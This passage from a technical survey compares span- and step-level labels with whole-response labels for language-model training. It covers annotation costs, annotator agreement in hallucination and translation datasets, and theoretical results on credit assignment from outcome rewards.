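| The same, with highlighted spans | 455 seconds | 791 |
| Check every step of an olympiad solution | 2.5 hours | 40 |

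A program that checks final answers only compares two strings, so once someone has written the problem and its answer, labeling another million solutions costs almost nothing. Human step labels, such as those Lightman and colleagues collected for PRM800K, cost more. No annotation tool can make them as cheap, because annotators have to read the solution and the program doesn't.

But such a program can't check the 78.5% of *Hard2Verify* solutions that answer open-ended questions, mostly proofs. Response labels for these are also expensive, because an expert has to read the proof line by line even to pass or fail it as a whole, and can save time only by stopping at the first error.

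### Labels made by machine

Language models can mark spans too, at a small fraction of the human price. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared models with crowdworkers on weather forecasts, football reports and other short texts that models had generated from data. Both kinds of annotator had the data and marked statements that contradicted it, along with other faults.

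| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 texts | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9 seconds |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 22 seconds |

The researchers then checked a sample of the marks and accepted as fully correct 49.5% of those made by models and 45.3% of those made by crowdworkers. The samples aren't quite comparable, because the models' marks also covered a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. But there is no sign here that paying more produced better labels. About half the marks from either source were not fully correct, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification test.

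Checking facts against the world costs more than checking them against supplied data. Obeso and colleagues built their dataset of hallucinated entities as follows:

1. Claude 4 Sonnet reads the question and the answer and copies out each name, date, number, citation or similar item.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each one.
3. It labels the item "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both count as hallucinated.
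4. A program looks for the copied text in the answer and discards any item without an exact match, since the annotating model occasionally invents a passage.

In 2025, labelling an answer of one to two thousand tokens this way cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. The price is 67 times what Kasner and colleagues paid to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet label a text. The answers were perhaps ten times longer, and searching probably accounts for much of the rest of the difference. At $0.70 each, the 22,000 long answers in the main training set would have cost about $15,400 to label.

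Obeso and colleagues audited the labels in two ways. First, a person labeled 50 randomly chosen items by searching the web, without seeing the model's labels, and the two matched on 84% of items. With a sample this small, the true figure could be from about 71% to 92%. Second, they had a model rephrase 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. The pipeline caught 729 of the errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

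The pipeline gave the right label to every passage it marked that contained an inserted error. The 175 errors it missed were all in passages it never marked for checking. In training, missed errors count as correct text, but unmarked tokens have a low weight in the loss, which limits the damage.

The false alarms may do more harm. Suppose an answer contains 100 checkable items and 20 are false. At the audited rates, the pipeline would flag 16 of the false items and 13 of the true ones, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. If only five items were false, almost four in five flags would be wrong. Real answers could also be harder to label, because this test used facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to look up.

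Rollout labelling needs no annotator, but it takes a lot of computation. Labelling one ten-step solution with eight continuations from each step means generating 80 partial solutions.

People and models can also share the work. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program marked likely translation errors and annotators corrected its marks. The time per error span fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with labels of the same quality. The saving per text may be smaller, because time per span also falls when annotators end up with more spans. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that annotators who started from an automatic system's marks took only 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. That study used the more detailed scheme with error categories, and people may need nearly as long to check an existing classification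 as to make their own.

Zouhar and colleagues could cut the annotation budget by almost another 25% by skipping translations that the program rated as likely to be correct. This makes sense for ranking translation systems, but in training data for a detector, it would leave out the errors that the program misses.

### Paying again later

The published times don't include preparation. CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot study on 100 answers to compile their list of 39 reasons for liking or disliking a span, and Wu and colleagues manually reviewed about 70 qualification tests to choose 15 workers. This fixed work makes up a larger share of the total in a small project.

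Local rewards can also increase the computation needed for training. In Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the classifier had to score the text again after every sentence. An answer of 50 sentences therefore takes 50 queries instead of one. Since each query covers everything written so far, the classifier processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 sentences instead of 50. A model built for the purpose can avoid this repetition. For question answering, the researchers put a separator before each segment and trained their reward models to give a score at every separator, so that one pass scores the whole answer. Training took about 1% longer than with a single preference reward.

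Labels also become less useful when the models that write the text change. Wu and colleagues didn't use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers because they had trained the reward models on the output of a much smaller model and doubted that the scores would carry over. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in the *Hard2Verify* solutions. Old training data is only part of the reason, since the problems are also harder and Pandit and colleagues count a true step as wrong if the solution doesn't justify it properly.

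Preference labels go out of date in the same way, but a program that checks answers can label a new policy's output the same day. Detector labels may last longer, because Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for one model on another model's annotated answers with little loss in performance.

When the labeling rules change, detailed labels can take less work to update than preferences. If Obeso and colleagues decided that "insufficient information" should no longer count as a hallucination, they could relabel the whole dataset with one line of code, as long as they had kept the three original labels. With only a preference, nobody can tell whether it depended on accuracy or style.

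This works only for questions the annotators answered. Wu and colleagues' workers did not check the facts in passages they had marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and these passages made up 76% of all marked spans. A developer who later wanted labels only for factual accuracy would have to pay someone to read them again.

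## How far annotators agree on spans and on whole responses

The usual way to check how reliable labels are is to have a second person label the same responses, though this adds further cost. Annotators generally agree more often on whether a response contains an error than on where the error is. The size of this difference depends on the size of the unit being labeled and the formula used to measure agreement.

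Suppose a 300-word answer gets a singer's year of birth wrong. One annotator marks "born in 2002", another marks "2002", and neither marks anything else.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact match between the spans | 0 |
| Intersection over union, in words | 0.33 |
| Overlap F1, in words | 0.5 |
| Share of all 300 words with the same label | 0.993 |
| Whether the sentence contains an error | 1 |

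Suppose one annotator marks three words and the other marks only one of those three. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words both marked by the number either marked, which gives 1/3. Overlap F1 divides twice the number of shared words by the combined length of the two spans, which gives 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 1/2. Although both annotators noticed the same mistake, a researcher could report anything from no agreement to complete agreement, depending on the measure.

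### Agreement by luck

Raw agreement looks high whenever errors are rare, because two people who mark almost nothing agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators flagged items at random, each at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

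Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of 1,000 sentences and agree on 92% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. They flag 60 of the same sentences and each flags another 40 alone, so when one flags a sentence, the other also flags it only 60% of the time. If each had flagged half of the sentences, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

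Wu and colleagues had two workers label each of 300 answers. Exact agreement on error span boundaries was low, even though the instructions asked for the shortest possible spans with one piece of information each. Agreement was much higher on whether a segment contained an error. The kappas below are rough estimates that assume both workers flagged errors about as often as workers did in the full dataset.

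| Question | Raw agreement | Share flagged | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sub-sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | about 48% | 0.66 |
| Does this sentence contain a false or unverifiable fact? | 92% | perhaps 20% to 32% | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Does the answer leave out information? | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

The question about the whole answer ranks second by raw agreement but last by kappa, because most answers were incomplete and two workers would often have agreed on that by chance. Omissions may be harder to judge than facts, so the low kappa doesn't show that larger units reduce agreement.

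Wu and colleagues also found that workers agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better, which they attribute to the error types' more concrete definitions. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for preferences between two answers, based on 100 items that all their annotators judged. If each answer won about half the time, two annotators picked the same one in roughly 74% of cases. A response-level label can therefore be quite unreliable if the question is vague.

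CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement among annotators on exact spans and the reasons for them. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so two people could object to the same passage and still start or stop at different words. The researchers also note that they never asked annotators to mark everything good or bad, so someone who left a sentence unmarked might still have agreed with another annotator's complaint about it.

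That defence of the highlights is fair, but it limits how a developer can use them. A program that gives 0 to every unmarked token would treat a missing mark as approval. CH-Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using the marks only to guide edits.

### What the span datasets report

Annotators of hallucination datasets make a narrower judgment than those who label preference data, and they were supposed to mark every error. *RAGTruth* (2024), whose labels were used to train several later detectors, covers text that models wrote from supplied documents. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields saw the source and six models' responses on one page. They marked each hallucinated span and sorted it into one of four types, based on whether it contradicted the source or lacked support, and whether the fault was evident or subtle. Two people labelled each response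 independently, and their labels were consistent for 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Part of the gap arises because a response in which neither person marks anything counts as agreement on the response but provides no spans to compare.

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in 14 languages, kept the labels of many annotators for each answer. A stretch of text gets a hard label if more than half of the annotators marked it, and a soft label if at least one did (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compared each annotator with the majority of the others on the 154 English test answers, which had about 11 annotators each. The average F1 was 0.288 for exact spans and 0.653 for individual characters.

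Only part of the disagreement comes from annotators drawing different boundaries around the same error. Belikova and Rykov looked at pairs of annotators who had both marked spans, but not identical ones. In 22.3% of these pairs, one annotator's spans were narrower versions of the other's. The remaining pairs include partial overlaps and errors that only one annotator marked.

Annotators can also disagree about whole outputs. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) describes an earlier competition in which people judged whether an entire output was a hallucination. Many outputs did not get nearly unanimous labels, as they would have if the answer were obvious. The organizers reviewed 200 of the annotations and could work out a sensible reason for each one. They caution that because each output had only a few annotators, some of the disagreement could depend on who happened to label it.

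For PsiloQA, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, replaced the human annotators with a model:

1. GPT-4o writes questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages.
2. Other models answer the questions without seeing the passages, which makes natural mistakes likely.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and tags the words that conflict with them.
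4. Automatic filters remove broken tags, subjective or incomplete questions, and refusals.

Three people marked spans in 100 English answers from PsiloQA. Their average pairwise IoU was 76.8%, compared with 56.1% between an annotator and the majority in English Mu-SHROOM. But the tasks differ, since PsiloQA's filters remove some ambiguous cases and most of its spans are under five words long.

GPT-4o's spans had an IoU of 71.0% with all the text that at least one of the three people marked. Its average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts marked characters above unmarked ones, was 84.3% against the people's averaged marks, while the people scored 80.1% against each other. The averaged marks of three people vary less than one person's, so GPT-4o's higher score doesn't show that it is more reliable than a person.

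*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) converted 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets, including RAGTruth and English Mu-SHROOM, to one format. It didn't collect new labels, check the existing ones or measure agreement again. Some of the source datasets tend to use minimal spans and others broad ones, so the same detector can appear to mark too much text on one dataset and too little on another.

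Huang and Lane's prompted GPT-5-mini detector at least partly overlapped 74.9% of the 10,066 reference spans. Its spans were on average 23 words too long when it marked too much and 31 words too short when it marked too little. Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 examine the spans that the detector had missed completely, and it classed 64% of them, or 16% of all reference spans, as mistakes by the human annotators. No person verified this classification, so it is better evidence that the labels need an audit than of how many are wrong.

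### When the mark is wider than the mistake

Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENOKI* that reference spans are often wider than the error. In one RAGTruth example, the source article names ambush attacks as the main cause of deliberate killings of police officers on duty. The summary blames Waze, a navigation app, and the annotators marked the whole sentence, which is about 118 characters long. A detector that flagged only "Waze" would get an IoU of about 0.03 with that label.

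Aggregation can widen spans further. In a Mu-SHROOM answer about the history of collage, three annotators marked "5th century BC", three marked "wall paintings in Pompeii", and one marked only "5". Merging all the marks gives a 56-character span that also contains harmless connecting words.

Rykov and colleagues give examples of the problem but don't measure how common it is. The narrowest span is also not always the right one to mark. The false claim about Waze combines a real app with a real statistic, so an annotator could reasonably mark the statistic alone or both the statistic and the app's name.

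ENOKI also introduces a dataset of long answers with automatic labels. Two people checked 100 of these answers and agreed on about 80% of characters, with a kappa of 0.58. The automatic labels scored an F1 of 0.867 by sentence but only 0.569 by span when compared with the labels the two people settled on.

### Lessons from machine translation

Translation researchers have long used both span labels and overall scores. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark every error with a category and a severity, and a formula typically deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Under direct assessment, they give only an overall score from 0 to 100. Error Span Annotation (ESA), from Kocmi and colleagues, is cheaper than MQM and replaces its error categories with an overall score.

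The same annotator is much less consistent about which spans to mark than about whether a passage contains an error. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM annotators repeat their work after two months. When an annotator had marked an error in a passage the first time, they marked some error in it again 61.9% of the time. But only 29.3% of individual errors overlapped with one from the other round, and only 11.6% also had the same severity and category.

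The researchers also compared several kinds of score with the official MQM scores from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which they treated as the standard. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores order the passages.

| Score for each passage | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Overall score alone | 0.209 |
| MQM formula, new annotators | 0.189 |
| ESA, calculated from the spans (two groups) | 0.170 and 0.236 |
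| ESA, overall score given after marking spans | 0.227 and 0.250 |

Overall scores did about as well as scores calculated from spans, even though both were judged against span labels. Marking errors and then giving an overall score worked best. For ranking whole translation systems, however, direct assessment did clearly worse than both MQM and ESA. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that direct assessment gives more weight to fluency and style. Averaging over many passages reduces random noise but does not remove a consistent bias like this.

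Much of the disagreement over spans comes from how thoroughly people look. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Russian translations without time pressure and found 4.66 per passage, compared with 0.65 for the WMT annotators. In-house annotators who used almost the same ESA procedure as WMT found 3.34, so who annotates and how long they take seem to matter more than the protocol.

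The professionals found 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators found only 21% of those the professionals had marked. The 90% is somewhat inflated, because passages without any WMT marks count as fully covered, and people who mark more text overlap with others more often by chance. Differences in thoroughness don't explain all the disagreement, since the professionals found 65% of the errors that the in-house annotators had marked, and the in-house annotators found 52% of those the professionals had marked.

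### Coarser units, soft labels and tolerant metrics

Wu and colleagues handled disagreement over span boundaries by using coarser units, so an annotator who marks "born in 2002" and one who marks only "2002" give the sentence the same label, but the error label then also covers the sentence's correct words. Coarser units don't help when one annotator misses the error entirely.

Soft labels preserve the disagreement. Suppose five people check "Egypt nationalized it in 1965", where the year is wrong. Three mark "1965", one marks "in 1965", and one marks the whole sentence. The share of annotators who marked each word is then

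- 0.2 for "Egypt", "nationalized" and "it"
- 0.4 for "in"
- 1 for "1965".

A detector can learn these shares directly as target probabilities, so Mu-SHROOM scored its entrants both on IoU with the hard labels and on the correlation between their predicted probabilities and the annotators' shares (*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). However, a share of 0.4 is ambiguous. Here it means that two people drew a wider boundary around an error that everyone saw, but elsewhere it could mean that three of five people thought a claim was true.

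Combining annotators' labels also removes individual annotators' mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators labelled single sentences with about 77% accuracy, but when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If each judgment were a yes or no and mistakes were independent, two annotators who agreed would be right 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or 92%, of the time. The 89% figure is close to this, which suggests that most mistakes were individual ones. The benchmark takes a majority vote on each sentence and derives the response label from those votes. Popov and colleagues likewise got steadier scores by averaging three in-house annotators, though this didn't increase the number of translation systems they could tell apart.

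Another remedy changes the metric instead of the labels. Span Coverage F1, which both *ENOKI* and *Mycelium* use, combines two shares:

- P, the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span
- R, the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span.

The score is 2PR / (P + R). A prediction of "2002" scores 1 if the reference is "born in 2002", but swapping the two gives a score of 0. Belikova and Rykov tested this metric on the Mu-SHROOM annotators, scoring each annotator against either what a majority of the others had marked or everything any of the others had marked. They also scored an artificial detector that flagged one character in every reference span.

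| Metric | Majority as reference | All marks as reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

A detector could easily exploit Span Coverage F1, because single characters get a perfect score. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it alongside character F1 or IoU. A narrow mark is enough for a reader who only needs to know where to look, but a program that deletes the marked text needs the right boundaries.

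### Noise or a difference in values

Averaging is the right way to handle disagreement if it comes from annotators' mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the random words 76% of the time and ESA annotators only 56%. These misses were mistakes, since nobody could sincerely prefer the random words. ESA annotators still gave the intact version a higher overall score in 86% of cases. If everyone who failed to mark the random words had scored at random, the figure would be about 78%, so some of them probably noticed the errors without marking them.

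Disagreement between two rounds by the same person is also mostly noise, since people's standards rarely change much in two months. *MQM Re-Annotation* offers a useful test for disagreement between people. Annotators revisit their own marks and other people's, and researchers compare how they treat the two. An annotator who accepts an error they had missed simply overlooked it the first time, while one who rejects it after a careful look probably applies a different standard from the person who marked it.

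Some of those standards depend on definitions. One of the datasets in SHAM-Bench labeled unsupported content "questionable", "benign" or "unwanted", and Huang and Lane reduced these to two labels, hallucinated and not hallucinated. Two annotators could agree that a summary adds a fact missing from its source but disagree about whether this harms the reader. Clearer instructions can settle how to label such a case, but someone still has to decide which rule suits the product.

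Other disagreements arise because people want different things. Popov and colleagues had translators rate accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation scored 80.81 for accuracy and 87.08 for fluency, while the best machine system, Dubformer, scored 83.65 and 84.08. Readers of a contract might prefer the machine translation for its accuracy, and readers of a novel might prefer the human one for its fluency, even if they agreed on every error in both. Both translations average 83.9 across the two criteria, so a reward model trained on the averages would score them about equally for both groups.

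## Credit assignment: what has been proved

If whole-response labels contain enough information to work out how good each step was, developers can do without step and span labels, which annotators often disagree about. Theorists have studied this by comparing a learner that sees only the total reward for each response with one that sees a reward for every step. Depending on the assumptions, learning from totals takes either modestly or exponentially more responses.

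In their model, a response is a sequence of H steps. Before each step the writer is in a state s, which contains everything about the text so far that matters for what follows. The writer adds a step a and earns a reward r(s, a). Process data list all H rewards for each response, while outcome data list only their sum. The goal is to learn a policy with the highest possible expected sum of rewards.

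### Working backwards from totals

Suppose sentences A, B and C have rewards that nobody has labelled, and three responses contain two sentences each.

| Response | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 |
| A and C | 1.1 |
| B and C | 1.0 |

Every sentence appears twice, so the rewards for the three sentences add up to half of 3.8, or 1.9. The response without C had a reward of 1.7, so C's reward is 0.2. By the same reasoning, B's reward is 0.8 and A's is 0.9.

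Now suppose every response contains all three sentences. Each total is 1.9, and a million responses are no more informative than one. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for A, B and C fit the data, but so do 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. This does no harm while the policy keeps writing all three sentences, because both sets of rewards give the same total. But if training leads the policy to drop a sentence, the data don't show whether to drop A or C.

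The data therefore have to include the choices that the new policy will make, a property called coverage. A common measure compares the new policy π with the policy π₀ that wrote the data:

C = max over s and a of d(s, a under π) / d(s, a under π₀),

where d is the probability that a response reaches state s and takes step a there. This is state-action coverage, and a lower C is better. Trajectory coverage is stricter, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses.

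These two measures can differ enormously. Suppose a response consists of 20 choices between two options, and earlier choices don't affect later states. A coin flip decided each choice in the data, while the new policy always takes the better option. The policy takes that option twice as often as it occurs in the data, so C is 2. But the policy also writes the same complete response every time, and that response appears in the data only about once in a million responses.

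### A bound for totals

Since each label belongs to a whole response, learning from totals seems to require trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that state-action coverage is enough. Their learner searches for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to every step and whose sums come as close as possible to the observed totals. With probability 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

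|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C log(N/δ) / n ).

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total, on a scale from 0 to 1, and J_r̂(π) is the total that the learned rewards predict. The symbol ≲ hides a constant. The other factors work as follows:

- n is the number of labelled responses. Halving the error takes four times as many.
- H is the number of steps. For the same error, n has to grow with H³, so doubling the length takes eight times as many responses.
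- C is the coverage of π. If it doubles, so does the number of responses.
- N is the number of reward functions the learner chooses from. Only its logarithm matters, so even a very large set is affordable.

Jia and colleagues describe learning from outcomes as no harder than learning from steps "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon H is the number of steps. Going from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the polynomial H³ by 8, but it multiplies the exponential 2^H by 1,024. Polynomial growth can still be large, since going from 10 to 1,000 steps multiplies H³ by a million.

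The theorem also provides a way to use outcome data in algorithms that require step rewards. The developer splits the data in half, fits r̂ to one half, and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other. A similar theorem covers preferences between responses, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards. When one response is far better than the other, annotators almost always choose it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

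### Errors that cancel

The total for a response can be right even when r̂ scores individual steps wrongly, for example if it overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3. The proof shows that, with good coverage, such mistakes also cancel in the responses a new policy generates.

Suppose two beginnings, A and A′, lead to the same state, and that either can continue with ending B or ending B′. The data contain three of the four combinations:

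- A + B = 1.2
- A + B′ = 0.9
- A′ + B = 1.0

The three totals determine the missing one, A′ + B′ = 0.9 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.7, so any r̂ that fits all three also gives the correct total for the fourth combination. They don't determine how to divide the 1.2 between A and B.

More generally, when many beginnings lead to a state and many endings follow it, the error in r̂ must be nearly the same on all the beginnings and the opposite on all the endings. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often as they appear there. Jia and colleagues apply this argument one step at a time, so they don't need to compare the probabilities of whole responses.

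The theorem therefore guarantees accurate totals but not accurate step labels. A learner could overrate every beginning by 0.3, underrate every ending by 0.3, and still find the best policy. The guarantee doesn't help a developer who needs a detector to show which sentence is wrong.

The proof also relies on different beginnings leading to the same state. In a language model that writes token by token, the state is normally the whole text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. State-action coverage then equals trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. In the example with 20 choices, C would rise from 2 to about a million.

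Keeping the new policy close to the policy that wrote the data limits the damage. If the new policy makes each token at most 1% more likely, a 500-token response becomes at most 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely. Another option is to define states by meaning, so that "the trip takes 2.5 hours" and "it lasts two and a half hours" lead to the same state. The theorem then applies only if the reward model treats such texts alike.

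### Counting the same success twice

Rollout labelling estimates Q-values. The Q-value of step a in state s is the expected reward if a policy μ finishes the response after that step. The advantage is the Q-value minus the expected reward before the step, so it measures what the step adds. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages are valid step rewards but that Q-values can be misleading.

The counterexample amounts to choosing one of two methods and then working carefully or carelessly. Method 1 earns a reward of 1 with careful work and 0 with careless work. Method 2 earns 2/3 with careful work and 1/2 with careless work. All the reward comes at the end, and the policy μ that does the rollouts always picks method 1 and works carelessly.

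| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, careful work | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Method 2, careful work | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |

A policy trained to maximize the sum of Q-values picks method 2 and loses a third of the available reward. The sum counts the same 0.5 twice, once for choosing the method and again as part of the 0.67.

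Advantages avoid this double counting. For any policy π, their sum averages J(π) − J(μ), and since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, maximizing that sum also maximizes the true reward. This holds even if μ is a poor policy, as it is here, provided the estimates are accurate. Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward, the drop in the score after each sentence, adds up correctly for the same reason. The counterexample shows that summed Q-values can fail, but not how often they do.

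### Fewer responses or fewer labels

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives bounds on how many responses a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each one. Each of the H steps in a response earns between 0 and 1, and the learner has to come within ε of the best policy. With good coverage, the number of responses needed grows as H⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Earlier work had shown that a learner that sees the reward for every step can need at least about H³/ε² responses. Learning from totals therefore takes up to about H times as many.

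However, each response in the process data has H labels, so H³ responses have H⁴ labels, which is no fewer than the learner needs with totals. In the worst case, then, step labels reduce the number of responses needed but not the number of labels, and the choice depends largely on what each kind of label costs. The lower bound also covers totals that are right only on average and can vary widely, so cleaner outcome labels might reduce the gap.

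*The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, derives a smaller gap for training a verifier on chains with no redundant steps. For chains of H steps, outcome labels require about H / ln H times as many examples as step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. Each 20-step chain would need 20 step labels to achieve the 6.7-fold reduction in examples.

Worked solutions help a learner in a different way from step rewards. Earlier results show that when each step fully determines the next, the number of examples required needn't depend on the chain's length if the learner sees every step, but can grow in proportion to length if it sees only final answers. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that no such general rule holds at a fixed accuracy when the steps are random.

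### Learners that collect their own data

In RLHF, the policy writes new responses as it learns, so it determines its own training data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proved that totals are nearly as good as step rewards in this setting too, again requiring about H times as many responses. The proof assumes bounded coverability, which means that some mixture of data would cover every policy the learner might consider.

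However, a learner that collects its own data can get stuck. In one example, a response has two steps, and only the second involves a real choice.

| Explanation | First step | Option 1 | Option 2 | Total with option 1 | Total with option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has tried only option 2, every total is 0.39, and both explanations fit. A learner that settles on the wrong one keeps choosing option 2 and never collects the evidence that would correct it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by having the learner favour explanations that fit the data and predict a high reward. The correct explanation predicts 0.40 for option 1, so the learner tries it.

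Without bounded coverability, the gap can be exponential even when there are only two steps. Chen and colleagues prove this with a problem that resembles the children's game of hot and cold. The learner picks a direction a in d-dimensional space and has to find a hidden direction v. Their similarity ⟨a, v⟩ is 1 for a perfect match, and the average rewards are

- first step: (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + bonus) / 3
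- second step: (1 − ⟨a, v⟩) / 3.

The bonus is positive only for a perfect match. With step rewards, the second reward shows how close each guess was, and about d²/ε² attempts are enough. With only the total reward, the similarity cancels, leaving 2/3 plus a third of the bonus. Every wrong guess then has the same expected total, so the learner has to test directions one by one, and the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

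This example is contrived, because whatever one step gains, the next has to lose. But it rules out a theorem that totals are always nearly as good as step rewards. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because no dataset of reasonable size could cover so many directions.

### When every step has to be right

A proof is valid only if all its steps are. If the reward is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, the outcome is the product of the step rewards instead of their sum. Ren and Xie proved that learning from such outcomes can take on the order of 2^H responses, even when C is at most 2.

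The difficulty is like opening a combination lock with H two-way switches. Random attempts almost never open it, and a failed attempt doesn't show which switches are wrong. If each switch had its own light, one attempt would reveal the combination. For 30 steps, the bound shows that at least 2²⁸ responses (about 268 million) are needed to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate down to 1/8.

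Language models rarely start from random guesses. If a policy gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, independently, about 12% of its solutions are right, which is plenty of successes to compare with failures. At 60% per step, only about one solution in 27,000 is right. The exponential bound therefore matters most for problems far beyond a policy's current ability, and the difficulty shrinks as the policy improves.

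Ren and Xie also show that some outcomes remain learnable even when they aren't simple sums of the step rewards. The main requirement is that differences between step rewards produce noticeable differences in the outcome.

### Early steps leave a faint signal

Even when successes are common, the outcome may provide little information about an early step. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. After 20 such steps, a solution that started on track has a 56% chance of ending on track, compared with 44% for one that started off track.

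Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, turns this into a general bound. To tell from outcomes whether step t was good or bad, a learner needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

labels. Here ε is the acceptable error, Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions differ right after the step, and η is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. In the example above, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81.

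With a million labels, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a learner can't reliably judge a step that comes more than about 110 steps before the end. If η is 0.7, the limit is 32 steps. More data barely helps, since doubling the number of labels at η = 0.9 extends the limit by fewer than seven steps.

Checking an intermediate result shortens the distance, so not every step needs a label. In Emadi's example, a manufacturing process has 50 stages. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test results, the limit is about 47 stages, and one check halfway through brings every stage within that limit.

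Emadi concludes that steps beyond the limit require step labels. That follows if the aim is to find the faulty step, but training a policy may require them less. If an early mistake barely changes the chance of success, a learner that can't detect it loses little reward, though many such losses could add up. Emadi also notes that the theorem by Jia and colleagues doesn't cover this setting, because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

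### Assumptions that fail in practice

The quality of an answer is rarely a sum over its sentences, since an omission, for example, is not in any of them. The model can include a penalty for omissions at the last step, but that reward then depends on everything written before it. Responses with different beginnings no longer reach the same state, so the argument from overlapping responses fails.

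The theorems also require the set of candidate reward functions to contain the true one, or something very close to it. Chen and colleagues allow a small mismatch at each step, but the resulting error can grow in proportion to the coverability times H². With H = 100 steps, a coverability of 10 and a mismatch of 0.001, multiplying the mismatch by the coverability and H² gives 100. The highest possible total reward is 1, so the guarantee is useless in this case, although a real learner might still do well.

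These comparisons also make step labels look better than they are by assuming that the learner with process data sees true step rewards, or at least rewards that are right on average. Real step labels come from annotators who disagree or from models that make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that process reward models can be biased and poorly calibrated, while outcome rewards are reliable if the program that checks the answers is reliable.

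The proofs are therefore strongest as objections to general claims. Outcome labels don't show where an error is, but developers can't dismiss them for that reason alone, because overlapping responses can supply much of that information. But when coverage is poor or the outcome is all-or-nothing, making up for missing step labels may take an impossibly large number of outcome labels.

### Enough examples but too much computation

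Most of these theorems are about how many examples a learner needs, not how much computation. The parity problem shows how different the two can be. The learner sees strings of bits and has to predict whether a hidden set of k positions contains an odd number of 1s. A program can treat the examples as equations and solve for the hidden positions, using slightly more examples than there are bits in each string. This is much harder with gradient-based training, because even k − 1 of the right bits provide no information about the answer.

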